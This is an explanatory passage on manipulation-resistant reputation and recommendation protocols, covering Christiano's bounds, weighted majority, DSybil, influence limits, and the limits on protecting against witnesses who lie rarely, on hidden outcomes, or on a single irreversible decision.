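The guarantee holds for every group of users who follow the protocol, no matter what the others do or how many there are. Nobody has to identify the honest group, and several groups with different tastes can have the guarantee at the same time. One of three conditions must hold: users can pay each other compensation, only one side has a stake in the deal (as when somebody chooses a film), or both sides can expect the same payoff on average.

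The protocol keeps a table of the probability that each pair of users should deal with each other, with every probability starting at 1. After each report, a learning algorithm related to weighted majority searches for adjustments that would have improved past results. An adjustment raises the probabilities within some group and lowers those between the group and outsiders. If an honest group does much worse than the benchmark, the adjustment for that group would have helped a lot, so the algorithm approximates it. Eventually, no group has much left to gain from an adjustment.

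Weighted majority could in principle do this by giving a weight to each of the 2ᴺ possible groups. Its extra loss would be only of order log 2ᴺ, which is proportional to N, but no computer could track that many weights for large N. Christiano's more compact calculation takes a feasible number of steps, though every user still has to track the whole community.

In the version where both sides receive the same payoff, the protocol records −ρ for any pair whose reports differ. Two honest users always agree, so a liar can damage only the records of pairs that include itself.

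### What it costs to find out who lies

Christiano also proves that no protocol can guarantee a shortfall below order ρ√(NT). The proof uses a community in which every payoff is a coin flip between a gain and an equal loss, so no protocol can expect to gain anything. After the last round, somebody picks a group that did well by luck, starting with half the users and adding each remaining user whose deals with the group so far came out positive. This group would have gained an amount of order ρ√(NT) by dealing only with its own members. A protocol can't tell in advance whether a group is honest or just lucky, so it must fall short of that amount.

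The lower limit per user is of order ρ√k, where k = T/N is the number of rounds per user, while the protocol's guarantee is of order ρk^(2/3). For k = 1,000, these are about 32ρ and 100ρ, ignoring constant factors. Christiano interprets the lower limit as the loss incurred while collecting enough evidence to identify each dishonest user. Honest users share this loss, so when they are a fraction α of the community, each bears 1/α times the per-user amount.

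When deals are noisy, honest users need many rounds to come out ahead. In the favour example, if half the users are honest, they are sure to come out ahead only after about 14,000 rounds per user, again ignoring constants. If 20% are honest, it takes 3.4 million. A protocol that matched the lower limit would need about 580 rounds in the first case and 22,500 in the second.

Christiano's later paper, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), reduces the loss in some settings. It studies a service that makes recommendations to many users and learns from their feedback. The extra loss per honest user over k decisions is roughly √(εk), where ε is the share of manipulative users. With 80% manipulators, that is about 9 units after 100 decisions and 89 after 10,000, or less than 0.01 units per decision in the second case. If the service also has data on who is friends with whom, ε becomes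 the share of honest users' friends who are manipulators, which is usually much smaller.

Fake accounts weaken the guarantee because the bound grows with N. Christiano says the 2014 bounds are too weak to discourage an attacker from creating many identities, and suggests that users could pay a deposit to cover any damage they might do. Users also have a reason to understate their payoffs, because the amount they owe others depends on what they report. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem from economics shows that no protocol can remove this incentive in general and still give the same guarantee.

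### A witness that waits for a lie worth telling

Suppose a truster places 500 orders of $10 each and then one of $10,000. A group of witnesses gives honest advice on the small orders and lies about the large one.

The limits on the number of mistakes still hold if liars are honest at first. Under the halving rule, the truster makes at most nine mistakes among 1,000 witnesses if one is always right, because the proof doesn't depend on when the liars start lying. In DSybil, a long record of correct votes doesn't help a fake account unless those votes helped Alice, and each bad story still halves its trust.

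The limits on money lost are much weaker. Nine mistakes on $10,000 orders cost $90,000, while all 500 small orders together are worth only $5,000. Christiano's 2014 guarantee has the same problem because its bound is proportional to ρ, the largest stake in any deal, so one rare but very large stake raises the bound for every round. Christiano suggests that rare large losses should be easier to handle, since they are strong evidence of dishonesty, but leaves this as an open question.

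Influence limits work best, because they limit the harm a witness can do according to how much it has helped. If a witness's advice has saved the truster $50 in total, its next lie can cost the truster at most $50 plus the allowance. But Resnick and Sami measure help and harm by prediction error and treat all items alike, so the truster has to weight each item by the money at stake to get this protection in dollar terms.

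A witness may also turn dishonest for good after years as the best adviser. By then, the weighted majority rule may have cut every other witness's weight to almost nothing. To fix this, Littlestone and Warmuth stop reducing a weight once it falls below a small fraction of the average weight. With 1,000 witnesses, β = 0.5 and a cutoff of 1% of the average, the truster makes at most 43 mistakes each time a new witness has to take over as the best adviser, provided that witness is always right from then on.

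### Outcomes that the truster never sees

If the truster never learns how its decisions turned out, it can't update any weights, and the limit of one half on what testimony can establish applies again. Witnesses can also limit their lies to outcomes that stay hidden. For example, they might report truthfully on delivery times, which the truster can check, and lie about whether a seller passes on its customers' personal data. Their good record on deliveries is then no evidence that their reports about privacy are true.

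The guarantees still hold in a weaker form if the truster sees a random sample of outcomes and the witnesses can't predict which. If the truster sees one outcome in ten and applies the halving rule to those, it makes about ten mistakes on average for each one it detects, so the limit rises from nine mistakes to an expected 90.

The sample isn't random when the truster only learns about orders it places. If liars with a majority of the weight call a good seller bad, the truster stays away and never finds out that they lied. They can do this to every good seller, and the weighted majority rule will never correct the error. DSybil avoids this problem because it ignores negative votes and Alice needs only some good stories, not all of them. In Christiano's 2014 protocol, the probability that a pair deals never falls below about k^(−1/3) for k rounds per user, or 10% at 1,000 rounds. Honest users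 therefore still occasionally deal with suspected cheats, which accounts for part of the shortfall.

A truster can also check witnesses' answers directly, at a cost. In *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (2018), Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues consider a "master" that sends the same computing task to several workers over the internet. The master can audit their answers, and it uses the audits to update each worker's reputation and to reward or punish workers who respond to incentives. For one of the four reputation formulas they compare, they prove that, under certain conditions, the master eventually always gets the right answer. The proof assumes a fixed group of workers and tasks with one correct answer. Malicious workers in the model always answer wrongly, so the proof doesn't cover one that answers correctly until the master trusts it.

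### One decision that can't be undone

A limit of nine mistakes does not protect a truster who makes only one decision, such as buying a house or permanently expelling a member from a group, because that decision can be one of the nine. The same is true of DSybil's limit and of Christiano's 2014 guarantee, which is trivial whenever there are no more rounds than users. In all three, the losses from learning whom to trust are spread over many decisions.

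Judging witnesses on smaller decisions helps only if they can't tell those decisions apart from the important one. Otherwise, liars can be honest on the smaller decisions and lie on the important one. Christiano (2016) observes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, the published version of the 2014 paper, that avoiding high-stakes uses is one of the few protections many existing reputation systems have.

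The 2017 bound is useful from the first decision if the service knows who is friends with whom. If 2% of honest users' friends are manipulators, the expected extra loss is of order √0.02, or about 0.14 of what is at stake, ignoring constants. Keeping that percentage low relies on manipulators finding it hard to befriend honest users.

Influence limits also hold from the first rating, since f new identities can do at most c total damage however they time their lies. But a truster with no record of its witnesses has to give honest ones the same tiny influence, so it decides almost entirely on what it already knows.
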